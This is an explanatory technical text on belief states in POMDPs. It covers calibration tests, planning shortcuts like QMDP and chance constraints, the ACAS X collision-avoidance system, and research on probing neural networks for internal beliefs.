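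*Proper scoring rules* penalise each belief in such a way that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to what happened. The table shows the expected penalties when there is a 77.5% chance that the tiger is where the sounds suggest.

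| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.775 (correct) | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| 0.970 (overconfident) | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| 0.500 (uninformative) | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both rules rank the correct belief first, but they disagree about the other two. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that the overconfident agent scores worse than one that has heard nothing. Its ranking is closer to the actual losses in this problem, since the agent with a belief of 0.50 would not open a door. Neither score shows the cause of a high penalty. Even the correct belief has a penalty of 0.53 here because the hearing is poor, so an engineer needs a second model or a record of earlier performance for comparison.

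### Checking the observations

A system often has to run for a long time before anyone learns the true state, if they ever do. But the filter already computes Pr(o | a, b), the probability of each observation before it arrives, and an engineer can compare these predictions with what the sensors report. For a Kalman filter, a standard test squares the gap between the reading and the prediction and divides it by the variance the filter expects for that gap:

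(o − m̄)² / (v̄ + r).

The squared difference between a reading and the filter's prediction, divided by the sum of their variances, should average 1 over many readings. In the earlier corridor example, the filter predicted 12 metres and both variances were 5. A reading of 13 metres gives 0.1, and a reading of 30 metres gives 32.4.

For the tiger agent, the equivalent test is how often the first two sounds at a new pair of doors match. If the agent hears correctly 85% of the time, they should match 74.5% of the time. The table shows this test applied to four faults. In each case, the agent has just heard two matching sounds and believes with probability 0.970 that the other door is safe.

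| Fault | True probability that the other door is safe | How often two sounds match |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing is 65% accurate | 0.775 | 54.5% |
| Two microphones share every error | 0.85 | 100% |
| A tiger is behind each door | 0 | 50% |
| The left and right channels are swapped | 0.030 | 74.5% |

With the first fault, 50 pairs of sounds will contain about 27 matches instead of the expected 37 or so, a shortfall of more than three standard deviations. The agent can collect this evidence without opening a door. With the shared microphones, the sounds match too often, so a test that looks only for surprisingly bad predictions will miss the fault. The third fault looks much like very poor hearing, and the engineer can't tell from the test that a state is missing. Swapped channels produce the same pattern of sounds as a working system, so the test can't detect them, and only opening a door would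 reveal the fault.

The crudest check raises an alarm when an observation's predicted probability falls below a threshold. It catches contradictions, such as reaching the goal in a cell that the belief had ruled out. But it can't detect a fault that produces only readings that are plausible under the model. Even when the tiger agent is 97% sure of one side, its model gives a sound from the other side a 17% probability, so an alarm set at 1% would stay silent even if the agent heard only random noise.

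The alarm can also go off too often. In Laser Tag, which has about 1.5 million possible observations, almost any reading may be improbable even under a perfect model. The alarm should therefore depend on how unusual a reading is compared with the others the model predicts. Even then, a system that takes ten readings a second and flags the most unusual one in 10,000 will raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

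## Engineering shortcuts that replace the belief

Maintaining a belief, planning from it and checking the model behind it all take computing time and engineering work, so many designers skip some of this work. Some of their systems still compute a belief but use only part of it to choose an action, and an operator could in principle read the rest. Others maintain no belief while they run, because the designer handled the uncertainty in advance by setting a safety margin, a worst case or a rule.

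### Acting on the most likely state

The simplest shortcut is to treat the most probable state as the truth and take the best action for it. The planner then solves only an MDP, which is much easier than a POMDP. But listening has no value once the tiger's location is treated as known, so in the tiger problem this controller listens only if the designer adds a rule for ties. With that rule, it listens once at a belief of 0.50, then opens the door opposite the sound at a belief of 0.85, when opening has an expected reward of −6.5. It averages −3.75 per step, while an agent that waits until it has heard two more sounds from one side than the other averages +1.08.

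The controller computes the full belief before discarding every state except the most likely one, so a display could still show the operator "85% left" just before the door opens. The operator would also need to know that the controller is about to act as if that probability were 100%.

A different problem arises when two states are almost equally likely. The lost office robot assigns a probability of 0.48 to the fourth floor and 0.47 to the seventh. A reading that fits the seventh floor only 5% better than the fourth would reverse their order and could send the robot back the way it came. The next reading might turn it round again.

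The shortcut works well when all the likely states call for the same action, or when a mistake does little harm and soon becomes obvious. A delivery robot that tries the wrong one of two neighbouring doors loses a few seconds, and a POMDP planner would be hard to justify just to save that time.

### QMDP and the agent that waits forever

QMDP uses the whole belief, but assumes that the agent will know the state after its next step. The planner first solves the MDP, which gives the value of each action in each state if nothing is hidden. It then averages those values over the belief and picks the action with the highest average:

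Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q_MDP(s, a), where Q_MDP(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V_MDP(s′).

V_MDP(s′) is the best value the agent could get from s′ onwards if it could see the state.

In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that can see the tiger earns 10 on every step, for a discounted total of 200. QMDP therefore values listening at −1 + 0.95 × 200 = 189, whatever the belief. It values opening the right-hand door at 110p − 100 + 190, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left. The two values are equal at p = 0.90, so the agent listens until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other, as the best policy does. This match is partly luck, because QMDP listens only when opening a door looks worse under the current belief, and it assigns no value to the information it gains by listening. When the accuracy of listening drops to 65%, the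 threshold stays at 0.90 and QMDP opens a door at a lead of four, while the best policy waits for a lead of five.

The flaw becomes obvious if the agent has a third action, "wait", which has zero reward, gives no information and leaves the tiger where it is. The table compares QMDP's values at a belief of 0.50 with the true values for an agent that acts optimally afterwards.

| Action at a belief of 0.50 | QMDP's value | True value |
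|---|---|---|
| Wait | 190 | 18.4 |
| Listen | 189 | 19.4 |
| Open either door | 145 | −26.6 |

QMDP chooses to wait because it assumes it will learn where the tiger is on the next step whether it listens or waits, and waiting avoids the penalty of 1 for listening. The belief is still 0.50 after waiting, so the agent makes the same choice at every step and never opens a door. It earns nothing, while a planner that takes future beliefs into account listens and earns 19.4. A display of the agent's belief would correctly stay at 0.50, but a display of its expected reward would stay at 190 even though the agent was earning nothing.

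QMDP is still attractive because it needs only an MDP solution and a weighted sum. It is often the better choice when the sensors report regularly whatever the agent does, because the agent then has no information-gathering actions for QMDP to undervalue.

QMDP's value for the best action is an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy, which makes it useful even to a designer who uses another shortcut. The bound holds because QMDP assumes the planner will see the true state after its next action, and seeing the state can only help. If a shortcut comes close to the bound in simulation, a full belief planner could add little. A wide gap, however, doesn't show that a better policy exists. In the original tiger problem, QMDP follows the best policy and earns 19.4 against a bound of 189.

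### Determinising and replanning

Other planners remove the randomness through *determinisation*, which replaces each uncertain outcome with a single one, usually the most likely. An ordinary planner can then look for one sequence of actions. The machine follows that sequence until something unexpected happens, then plans again from where it is. A well-known example is FF-Replan, which Yoon, Fern and Givan presented in 2007 as a baseline for probabilistic planning.

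Replanning works if the machine can recover from the surprise. A robot that overshoots an intersection can find a new route from the next one. In the tiger problem, an agent that assumes its hearing is always right plans to listen once and then open the door where it didn't hear the tiger, and it expects to earn 9. Its true average is −7.5, and it has no reason to replan until it has already opened the tiger's door.

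A planner can also determinise what the agent will observe while keeping the belief. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, use a search of this kind in which every node is a belief. The planner simulates an action, draws an observation, updates the belief and continues from there as if that observation were certain to come. Each step adds

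−r̂ − λ log p̂ + α ĥ + cost(a)

to the cost of the path. Here r̂ is the expected reward, p̂ is the probability of the observation and ĥ is the entropy of the new belief. The λ term makes it expensive to count on a lucky observation, and the α term favours paths that leave the agent less uncertain.

In the tiger problem, the path "listen, hear left, listen, hear left, open the right-hand door" has an expected reward of 4.7. The true average per door is 4.0, because the sounds sometimes disagree and the agent has to listen for longer. With λ = 1, the penalty for assuming two matching sounds is about 1.0, which here more than offsets the 0.7 overestimate.

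Curtis and colleagues state that their planner is not optimal but was good enough for every problem they tried, including the tiger problem and a physical robot that searched rooms for an apple. They chose it for speed. It can merge paths that reach the same belief, which they found necessary on many of their larger grid problems. An operator can still look at the belief, which in the apple search is a map of where the apple might be. The plan is harder to use because it is a single path that doesn't show what the robot will do if it sees something unexpected.

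U-PLAN, an older system that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, makes a separate plan for each possible starting state and aims for plans that merge easily into one. These plans could give the operator more useful information by showing when the robot needs to know its location. If the robot doesn't know whether it is on the fourth or seventh floor, it can drive on while the plans for both floors agree. At the first step where they differ, it needs to read a sign or ask the operator.

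### Safety margins and chance constraints

Robots commonly allow for position errors by treating every obstacle as larger than it is. The planner works with a single estimated position and keeps its route outside the inflated obstacles. The designer represents all the uncertainty with one margin chosen beforehand, which stays the same when the robot loses track of where it is.

A *chance constraint* instead limits the probability of a collision, which the planner calculates from its current belief. The table compares a fixed margin of 0.5 metres with a chance constraint that allows a 1% risk of collision. In both cases, the robot passes an obstacle on one side and its position error is normally distributed.

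| Standard deviation of the position error | Risk with the fixed margin | Margin needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | Practically zero | 0.12 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.6% | 0.47 m |
| 0.50 m | 16% | 1.16 m |

The fixed margin is larger than necessary in the first row and too small to be safe in the last. It can also make a task impossible. A robot half a metre wide has 0.35 metres to spare on each side of a 1.2-metre doorway, so a margin of 0.5 metres rules the doorway out permanently. Under the chance constraint, the robot may go through once its standard deviation falls below about 0.14 metres, so it can be worth finding a landmark first. An operator could see both the current risk and the accuracy the robot still needs.

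But a chance constraint is unreliable when the belief is wrong. The stationary robot described earlier, whose sensor was consistently a metre off, ended up with a standard deviation of 22 centimetres around the wrong location. A 1% constraint would give it a margin of 0.52 metres, about half of what it needs. A fixed margin of 1.2 metres would have covered the error, because it doesn't shrink when the filter becomes overconfident. A fixed margin is therefore safer where there is plenty of space and nobody has checked the filter's calibration. A designer can also combine the two by setting a minimum margin and letting the belief widen it. None of these margins helps the robot that can't tell which of two floors it is on, because the ​margin is added around the stairwell on the fourth-floor map, while the robot may be next to a different stairwell on the seventh.

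Chance constraints become harder to define when a plan has many steps. A common approach is to add up a safety measure over the plan, average it over possible future observations and compare the result with a limit. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) object that the average can meet the limit even when some of the possible outcomes do not. For example, a robot might enter a corridor where it will receive one of two equally likely readings, after which its collision risk is either zero or 10%. The average is 5%, so a 5% limit permits the plan, although half the time the robot ends up with twice the permitted risk.

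Some of these planners also apply the limit only to the whole plan, as evaluated from the start. When the robot replans, it applies the limit again from its new position, so it will not behave as the original plan assumed. A *shield*, which blocks actions that break a safety rule, can cause a similar mismatch. If the shield operates outside the planner, the planner may rate a route highly because of a later action that the shield will forbid.

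Zhitnikov and Indelman remove unsafe actions from the search tree, along with their contribution to the averages stored higher up. The operator can stop the search at any time and get an action that is safe according to the part of the tree built so far. In their simulations, this action was much safer than the baseline's even after a very short search. The guarantee does not cover futures outside the tree or errors in the particle filter that supplies the belief.

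### Planning within a fixed bound

Engineers sometimes know the largest possible error but not how likely each size of error is. A worst-case planner accepts a route only if it is safe for every position within the bound. The previous section applied the same idea to a set of models, where it made the tiger agent very cautious. With position errors, how much the planner loses by being cautious depends on how the errors combine.

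Suppose a robot starts within 0.3 metres of its estimated position, and each metre of driving adds an error of at most 0.05 metres in either direction. After 100 metres without a landmark, the total error could reach 5.3 metres if every error were as large as possible and in the same direction. Allowing for that much error would rule out almost any corridor. If the errors are instead independent and equally likely to take any value within their bounds, the standard deviation of the total is 0.34 metres, and the chance that it exceeds a 0.8-metre margin on a given side is about 1%.

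If a worn wheel pulls the robot to the left on every metre, the 0.8-metre margin is far too small, but the worst-case bound still holds. An operator who sees only the 5.3-metre bound can't tell whether this is happening. Worst-case planning is the better choice when even one failure is unacceptable, the bound has a physical basis, and the robot gets position fixes often enough to keep the bound small.

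### Compiling the policy into a finite-state controller

A finite-state controller is another name for the policy graph from the first section. Kaelbling and colleagues derived one for the tiger problem. They computed the best discounted policy for longer and longer horizons and found that its structure stopped changing at 56 steps. Since each additional step repeated the same pattern, they could redraw the arrows between steps as loops within a single graph. They then deleted the nodes that an agent starting with a belief of 0.50 can never reach.

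The resulting controller for the tiger problem follows the rule "listen until one side leads by two". It needs five nodes, one for each lead from two on the left to two on the right, and the agent acts optimally without storing a probability. With 65% accuracy the required lead is five, so the controller needs 11 nodes. Both versions of the problem are the same size, so the number of nodes can't be predicted from the size of the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general limit on the size of the best controller.

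In this case an engineer can label the nodes with the matching beliefs: 0.50, then 0.85 and 0.970 on either side. Those labels depend on the assumed accuracy of 85%. If the true accuracy is 65%, the label 0.970 is wrong, but "two more sounds from the left than from the right" still correctly describes what the agent heard. An operator who knows that the microphone is faulty could use the count more safely than the probability. Few controllers are this easy to read, as the earlier grid with the two-node policy showed.

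The controller also can't adapt to a new instruction. If the operator learns that the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 1,000 instead of 100, opening a door at a lead of two has an expected reward of −20.5. An agent with an explicit belief can keep it and recompute only its policy. The finite-state controller has to be replaced with one that waits for a lead of four to maximize long-run reward. A controller makes most sense for a fixed task on a small processor, especially if it has few enough nodes for an engineer to check them all before the machine runs.

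### ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance uses several of these shortcuts. Regulators require large commercial aircraft worldwide to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues advisories to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS keeps a single estimate of each aircraft's position and speed. It extends both paths in straight lines and issues an advisory if the time to closest approach and the expected distance are both small. When choosing the advisory, it assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds and then accelerate at a standard rate. Many hand-written rules compensate for sensor noise and for pilots who behave differently.

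Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, illustrate the weakness of this design with the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS issued an advisory to climb to one crew and an advisory to descend to the other. The first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and the rules did not let TCAS reverse the other aircraft's advisory. Engineers later changed the logic for that situation.

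ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), replaces the rules with a table of penalties. Designers assign a large penalty to a near collision and small ones to alerting the pilots, strengthening an advisory or reversing it. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and calculates the expected penalty for every advisory in every situation, using a model that includes random aircraft movements and a range of pilot response times. The problem has up to 10 million states, but in 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

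In flight, ACAS X repeats the following steps every second:

1. The surveillance system takes new measurements of nearby aircraft.
2. A tracker converts them into weighted samples of the possible positions and velocities.
3. The system looks up the costs of each advisory for the samples and averages them by weight.
4. It issues the advisory with the lowest average cost, or none.

Step 3 is a QMDP calculation because the table assumes a known state and the uncertainty comes from the samples. A simplified example with invented costs shows how its result can differ from a decision based on a single estimate.

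| Decision | Cost if the intruder will pass below (weight 0.6) | Cost if it will pass above (weight 0.4) | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 2 | 60 | 25.2 |
| Descend | 60 | 2 | 36.8 |
| No advisory yet | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A system that relied on the likelier path would tell the pilot to climb, while the weighted calculation leads the system to wait for better information. As in the tiger problem, QMDP underestimates the risk of waiting, because its table is computed as if the exact positions will be known a second later. This assumption does less harm in the air because the sensors send new measurements every second and the calculated risk of waiting rises as the aircraft approach each other, so the system can't wait forever. It could still alert somewhat late if the tracking stayed poor.

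ACAS X has an explicit belief, but its pilots don't see the samples, their spread or the costs. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that ACAS X uses the same set of advisories as TCAS. With TCAS, a traffic display shows the other aircraft's relative position and altitude, a voice calls out an instruction such as "Climb, climb", and coloured zones on an instrument mark which vertical speeds to reach and which to avoid. Pilots have only seconds to respond, so they would have little time to weigh a probability.

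Uncertainty can still cause pilots to receive contradictory instructions. The first version of ACAS X that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. After nine rounds of adjustment, ACAS X issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS.

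The main published results come from the developers' own simulations. The safety measure is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near collision when the system is in use divided by the probability when it is not.

| Change compared with TCAS | Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Holland and colleagues, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 47% lower | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 40% fewer | 59% fewer in the abstract, 50% in the text |
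| Alerts when aircraft are safely separated by 500 ft | 56% fewer | 67% fewer |
| Alerts on parallel runway approaches | 38% more | Not reported |
| Advisories that the system later strengthens | Not reported | 6% more |

Kochenderfer and colleagues also claim a 54% improvement in safety, but their risk ratios of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X give a reduction of 46%. The 54% is the share of the risk that remains. The two papers are also hard to compare because the risk ratio for TCAS itself is 0.036 in the second. The increase on parallel approaches occurred because the developers had left those approaches out of the model when they computed the table. They later made a separate table for them.

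European simulations found a much smaller benefit. *Avoiding Airborne Collisions by Improving Surveillance Data in the Cockpit*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, reports a safety improvement of up to 16% when all aircraft carry ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. None of these figures isolates the benefit of the weighted samples, because ACAS X also differs from TCAS in its table, its penalties and its model of pilots.

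Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, but it's unclear how many aircraft use it. FlightGlobal reports that European law has allowed it as an alternative to the current system, TCAS, since March 2025, and that airlines do not have to install it. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes it as already in service and replacing TCAS as airlines update their equipment. But undated FAA slides, made in March 2022 or later, list no certifications granted under the agency's standard for the system.

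Even the installed system does not always act on its table. At low altitude, both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress instructions to climb or descend, whatever the calculated risk. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac river in Washington. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* quotes the FAA's TCAS programme manager, who told investigators that both systems would have given only a traffic alert. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

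## Learned memories that stand in for a belief

Most of the shortcuts in the previous section start from a model written by a designer, but often nobody has such a model. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that an agent can't compute a belief without one, so a machine that has to learn its task by trial and error can't use beliefs. It can instead keep a memory of limited size, update it after every action and observation, and learn which actions suit which memories. The memory may hold as much information as a belief would, or far less, and its parts have no labels such as "fourth floor" and "seventh floor".

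### Predicting observations instead of naming states

A *predictive state representation* (PSR), which Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2001, describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of what it could observe next. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear left". A test's prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The agent stores predictions for a few *core tests* and can calculate the prediction for any other test as a weighted sum of them.

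In the tiger problem, two core tests are enough: "listen, hear left" and "listen, hear right".

| Sounds heard so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Prediction for "hear left" | Prediction for "hear right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left | 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.255 |
| Left, left | 0.970 | 0.829 | 0.171 |

If x and y are the predicted probabilities that the next sound will come from the left and from the right, the probability that the next two sounds both come from the left is 0.8725x − 0.1275y, which is 0.3725 at the start. After hearing the first sound from the left, the agent divides this by 0.5, the probability it had assigned to that sound, and gets 0.745 as its new prediction for another sound from the left. It can also calculate expected rewards this way. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 33.6x − 123.6y, which is −45 at the start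 and +6.7 after two sounds from the left. A belief would give the same values, but none of these formulas includes a variable for the tiger's location.

One of the weights is negative, which could not happen in a POMDP, where every entry in the model is a probability. Singh, James and Rudary (2012) explain in *Predictive State Representations*, first presented in 2004, that allowing negative weights makes PSRs more general than POMDPs. A POMDP with k states never needs more than k core tests, but there are systems with only three core tests that no finite-state POMDP can reproduce.

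An engineer can check the figure of 0.829 by counting sounds, without opening any doors. If hearing were only 65% accurate, a PSR learned from recorded sounds would predict a probability of 0.58 that the third sound comes from the left, and it would not produce the mistaken 0.970.

But an operator who wants to know where the tiger is needs a further step. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) converts a belief to a predictive state by multiplying the belief by a matrix that lists the probability of each core test in each state. Here the operator can reverse the conversion only by knowing that hearing is 85% accurate, which gives (0.829 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.970. Sometimes the conversion can't be reversed. For example, a robot that switches off an alarm it can't hear changes the world without changing any prediction about its own sensors.

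*Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) divides building a PSR into two steps, finding the core tests and then learning the weights. Both steps are manageable when the planner can observe only two sounds. With a camera, almost no sequence of images occurs twice, so the designer needs some way to learn which differences between histories matter.

### What a memory has to preserve

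Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*, set out what a memory must do if the agent is to lose nothing by relying on it. Let z be the memory that the agent has after history h. It is an *information state* if it meets two conditions:

- z gives the same expected reward for every action as the full history would;
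- z gives the same probabilities for the agent's next memory as the full history would.

A belief meets both conditions, and so does the tiger agent's count of how far one side leads. The last sound alone fails the first condition, because an agent that remembers only that sound can't tell "left, left" from "right, left". Opening the right-hand door is worth +6.7 after "left, left" but −45 after "right, left".

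Neither condition mentions hidden states or requires the memory to predict observations. If the office robot's deliveries follow the same route on every floor, its memory can meet both conditions without recording the floor. Subramanian and colleagues also give a stricter alternative to the second condition, which is often easier to check. It requires that the agent can update z from the latest action and observation alone, and that z predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. A memory that meets this alternative has to record the floor if the wall signs differ between floors.

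Learned memories rarely meet these conditions exactly. An *approximate information state* may be wrong about the expected reward by up to ε and about the distribution of the next memory by up to δ. Subramanian and colleagues prove that planning from such a memory costs only a bounded amount of reward. If the same limits apply at every step, and δ is the largest error in the probability of any set of next memories, the loss is at most

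2(ε + γκδ) / (1 − γ),

where κ is the gap between the highest and lowest values that the planner computes. Each step adds an error of at most ε + γκδ, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up those errors over the future. The factor of 2 allows for a planner that overrates the action it takes and underrates the best one.

The bound can be too loose to help. Suppose the tiger agent's memory determines the correct belief only to within 0.01. The expected reward for opening a door can then be wrong by 1.1. With γ = 0.95, the bound allows a loss of 44 from that error alone, although the best agent earns only 19.4 in total. The actual effect of such an error would at worst be that the agent listens a little longer than it should. The two conditions are more useful as a training target, since a designer can measure both errors on recorded data and adjust the memory to reduce them. *AURA* (2026) applies them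 to the memory of robot policies.

When a memory fails the conditions badly, the agent's behaviour becomes harder to interpret. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells. In each cell, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent on, while the other gives −1 and sends it back to the start. Some cells look alike but require different actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always responds to the same view with the same action earns at most 4.0, while an agent that ignores what it sees and follows a fixed schedule of actions earns 10. In another example, an agent with no observations and no memory does best by acting at random, choosing one of its two actions about 39% of the time. That 39% describes only how often the agent picks the action, but an operator could easily mistake it for a degree of belief about the world.

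### Recurrent policies and world models

A common form of learned memory is a *recurrent neural network*. It keeps a list of numbers, here called its memory vector, and at each step computes a new vector from the old one, the last action and the new observation. A second part of the network turns the vector into an action, or into an estimated Q-value for each action. The update has the same inputs as a Bayes filter, but the network learns its formula during training.

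In recurrent Q-learning, the network estimates the Q-value of the action it takes. Training compares this estimate with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. It calculates the adjustments by working backwards through the earlier steps. If the correct turn at a junction depends on a sign that the agent passed 50 steps before, a wrong turn can therefore change how the network stores the sign.

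The correct Q-values depend on the history only through the belief, so training pushes the memory to keep the parts of the belief that affect them. It doesn't push the memory to keep information that never affects a Q-value, because losing that information causes no error in the Q-values. Suppose the office robot trains on a hundred deliveries for which the floor is irrelevant. If the operator later wants to know which floor the robot is on, its memory may not contain the answer, even though the robot passed a sign a moment ago.

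A *latent world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen next, replacing the transition and observation models that a designer would otherwise write. It is "latent" because it makes its predictions in its own learned codes. In the Dreamer family of agents, the network predicts a distribution over its next code and then corrects it when the observation arrives, much like the two steps of a Bayes filter. But because the codes come from training, they need not correspond to things like a floor or a door.

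A world model's memory depends on what its designer trains it to predict. Dreamer learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, so its memory tends to retain visible details whether or not they matter. It can still omit a warning light that covers only a few pixels. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learns to predict only rewards, long-run values and its own choice of moves, so its training does not directly encourage it to retain other information.

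### Looking for beliefs inside networks

Researchers test whether a network has something like a belief by choosing a task small enough that they can compute the correct belief themselves. They record the network's internal numbers, its *activations*, while it runs. Then they either fit a *probe*, a separate model trained to predict the correct belief from the activations, or measure how closely the activations and the correct belief are related.

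Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five types of recurrent network with Q-learning. They measured *mutual information*, which is how much information, in bits, the memory vector contains about the belief. In their T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor and has to turn the right way at the end. With a corridor of length 50, a perfect memory would carry 6.67 bits. The best policies reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

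In Mountain Hike, the other task, the agent climbs towards a summit and can measure only its altitude, with some noise. On both tasks, networks whose memories contained more information about the belief generally received more reward.

| Task | Linear correlation between information and reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
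| T-Maze, length 50, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, agent doesn't know which way it faces | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The strongest correlation comes from a task with no uncertainty. Every move works, so the agent can always deduce exactly where it is, and a high score shows good record-keeping but is weak evidence of how well the agent handles doubt. The third and fifth rows are better evidence of that. The training method also matters. An agent that recognises the junction needs to remember only one bit to turn correctly. To predict its discounted reward, it must also know how far away the treasure is, because a treasure worth 4 at the junction is worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor. A network trained only to choose actions might therefore remember much less than one trained to predict reward.

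Lambrechts and colleagues also added randomly drifting quantities that the agent could observe but that had no effect on its reward. During training, the memory's information about these quantities fell while its information about the relevant state rose. With four added quantities in the T-Maze, however, the memory still carried more bits about them than about the maze. These amounts kept changing long after the policy had become optimal, so two agents that behave identically may differ in what an engineer can read from their memories.

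Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared entire computations. Meta-training gives a network a new task in every episode, for example a coin with an unknown bias, so the network has to learn about the task from what it sees during the episode. The researchers used ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with two slot machines, all chosen so that they could calculate the best possible behaviour. The networks' behaviour became almost indistinguishable from this optimum.

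They then fitted a map from each network's memory to the statistics that the ideal agent keeps, such as the number of heads and tails, and another map in the opposite direction. The first map worked well in almost all cases. The second was less reliable, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, a network's memory may differ after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, although the ideal agent's memory is the same after both.

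On the gambling tasks, the memories of untrained networks often mapped onto the ideal statistics about as well as those of trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". A large random network is likely to end up in a different state after every history, so its memory preserves the whole history, and a flexible probe can compute the statistics from it. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's success on a trained network with its success on an untrained one before crediting the result to learning.

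In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with hidden states. They illustrate this kind of process with a simple one that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After seeing "0, 1", an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "1, 0", the next symbol is equally likely to be the 0 or the 1 of the pattern. The correct prediction in both cases is 50% for each symbol, but the observer is certain of the hidden state only in the first. An operator who saw only the network's output probabilities couldn't tell the two cases apart.

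Their first experiment used a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, recovered this fractal from a network layer with 64 activations. The fractal emerged gradually during training. The probe still recovered it when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

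The second process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on them, and an observer can hold 36 different beliefs about it. Many of these beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the correct beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions only loosely (R² = 0.31). The probe found the full pattern only after the researchers combined all the layers.

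This is good evidence that prediction training can produce a belief in a form that is easy to read. But the processes had at most five hidden states and three symbols, and the networks only made predictions and did not choose actions. For realistic tasks, Shai and colleagues expect a full belief to need more dimensions than the network has, so any belief would have to be compressed. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without storing the beliefs in linear form, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network has no belief.

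### Does the agent use the belief?

A belief can be decodable from an agent's memory without influencing what the agent does. The belief is a function of the history, so any memory that preserves the history also contains the belief in some form. In Lambrechts and colleagues' study, which measures only association, the memory carried information about some quantities even though that information could not improve any action. Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether their networks use the beliefs they represent to perform Bayesian updates.

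To test this, a researcher can change the activations and watch what the agent does. Suppose a network has learned the tiger problem and has just heard two sounds from the left. The probe reads 0.970, and the network is about to open the right-hand door. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads 0.50, disturbing everything else as little as possible. If the network now listens instead, what the probe reads has some influence on the choice. If it still opens the door, the probe may have found a copy of the belief that the policy does not use. The researcher can then play one more sound from the left. If the network updates its belief like a Bayes filter, the probe's reading should rise from 0.50 to 0.85.

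Kenneth Li and co-authors ran this kind of experiment in 2022 on a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. They edited the activations so that their probes decoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This is much stronger evidence than decoding alone. However, Othello has no hidden information, so the network was tracking a known position and didn't have to represent several possible ones.

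Mikulik and colleagues' second map comes close to an intervention on uncertainty. They converted the ideal agent's statistics into a network memory, passed that memory to the network's output stage and compared the resulting behaviour. The match was noticeably worse than when they converted in the other direction. The ideal statistics leave out details that the network normally stores, so the converted memory may not have been one the network would ever reach. Any edit to activations carries the same risk, so a strange reaction may show only that the edit put the network in an unfamiliar state. A lack of reaction is also hard to interpret when the belief is spread over several layers, because the unedited layers may still hold the old value.

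In 2025 Piotrowski, Riechers, Filan and Shai analysed small transformers trained on similar hidden-state processes and concluded that the attention layers perform a constrained form of Bayesian updating. The constraint comes from the architecture, which processes earlier symbols in parallel instead of revising a single belief step by step. This explains how a network can form something like a belief, but it doesn't show that a robot's policy acts on one.

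### What an operator could read

Without a probe, the operator of a recurrent policy can see the chosen action and, if the network computes them, the estimated Q-values. The Q-values may show that the choice matters little, but not why. The office robot might rate two routes equally because it has not determined its location, or because it has located itself exactly and both routes are good.

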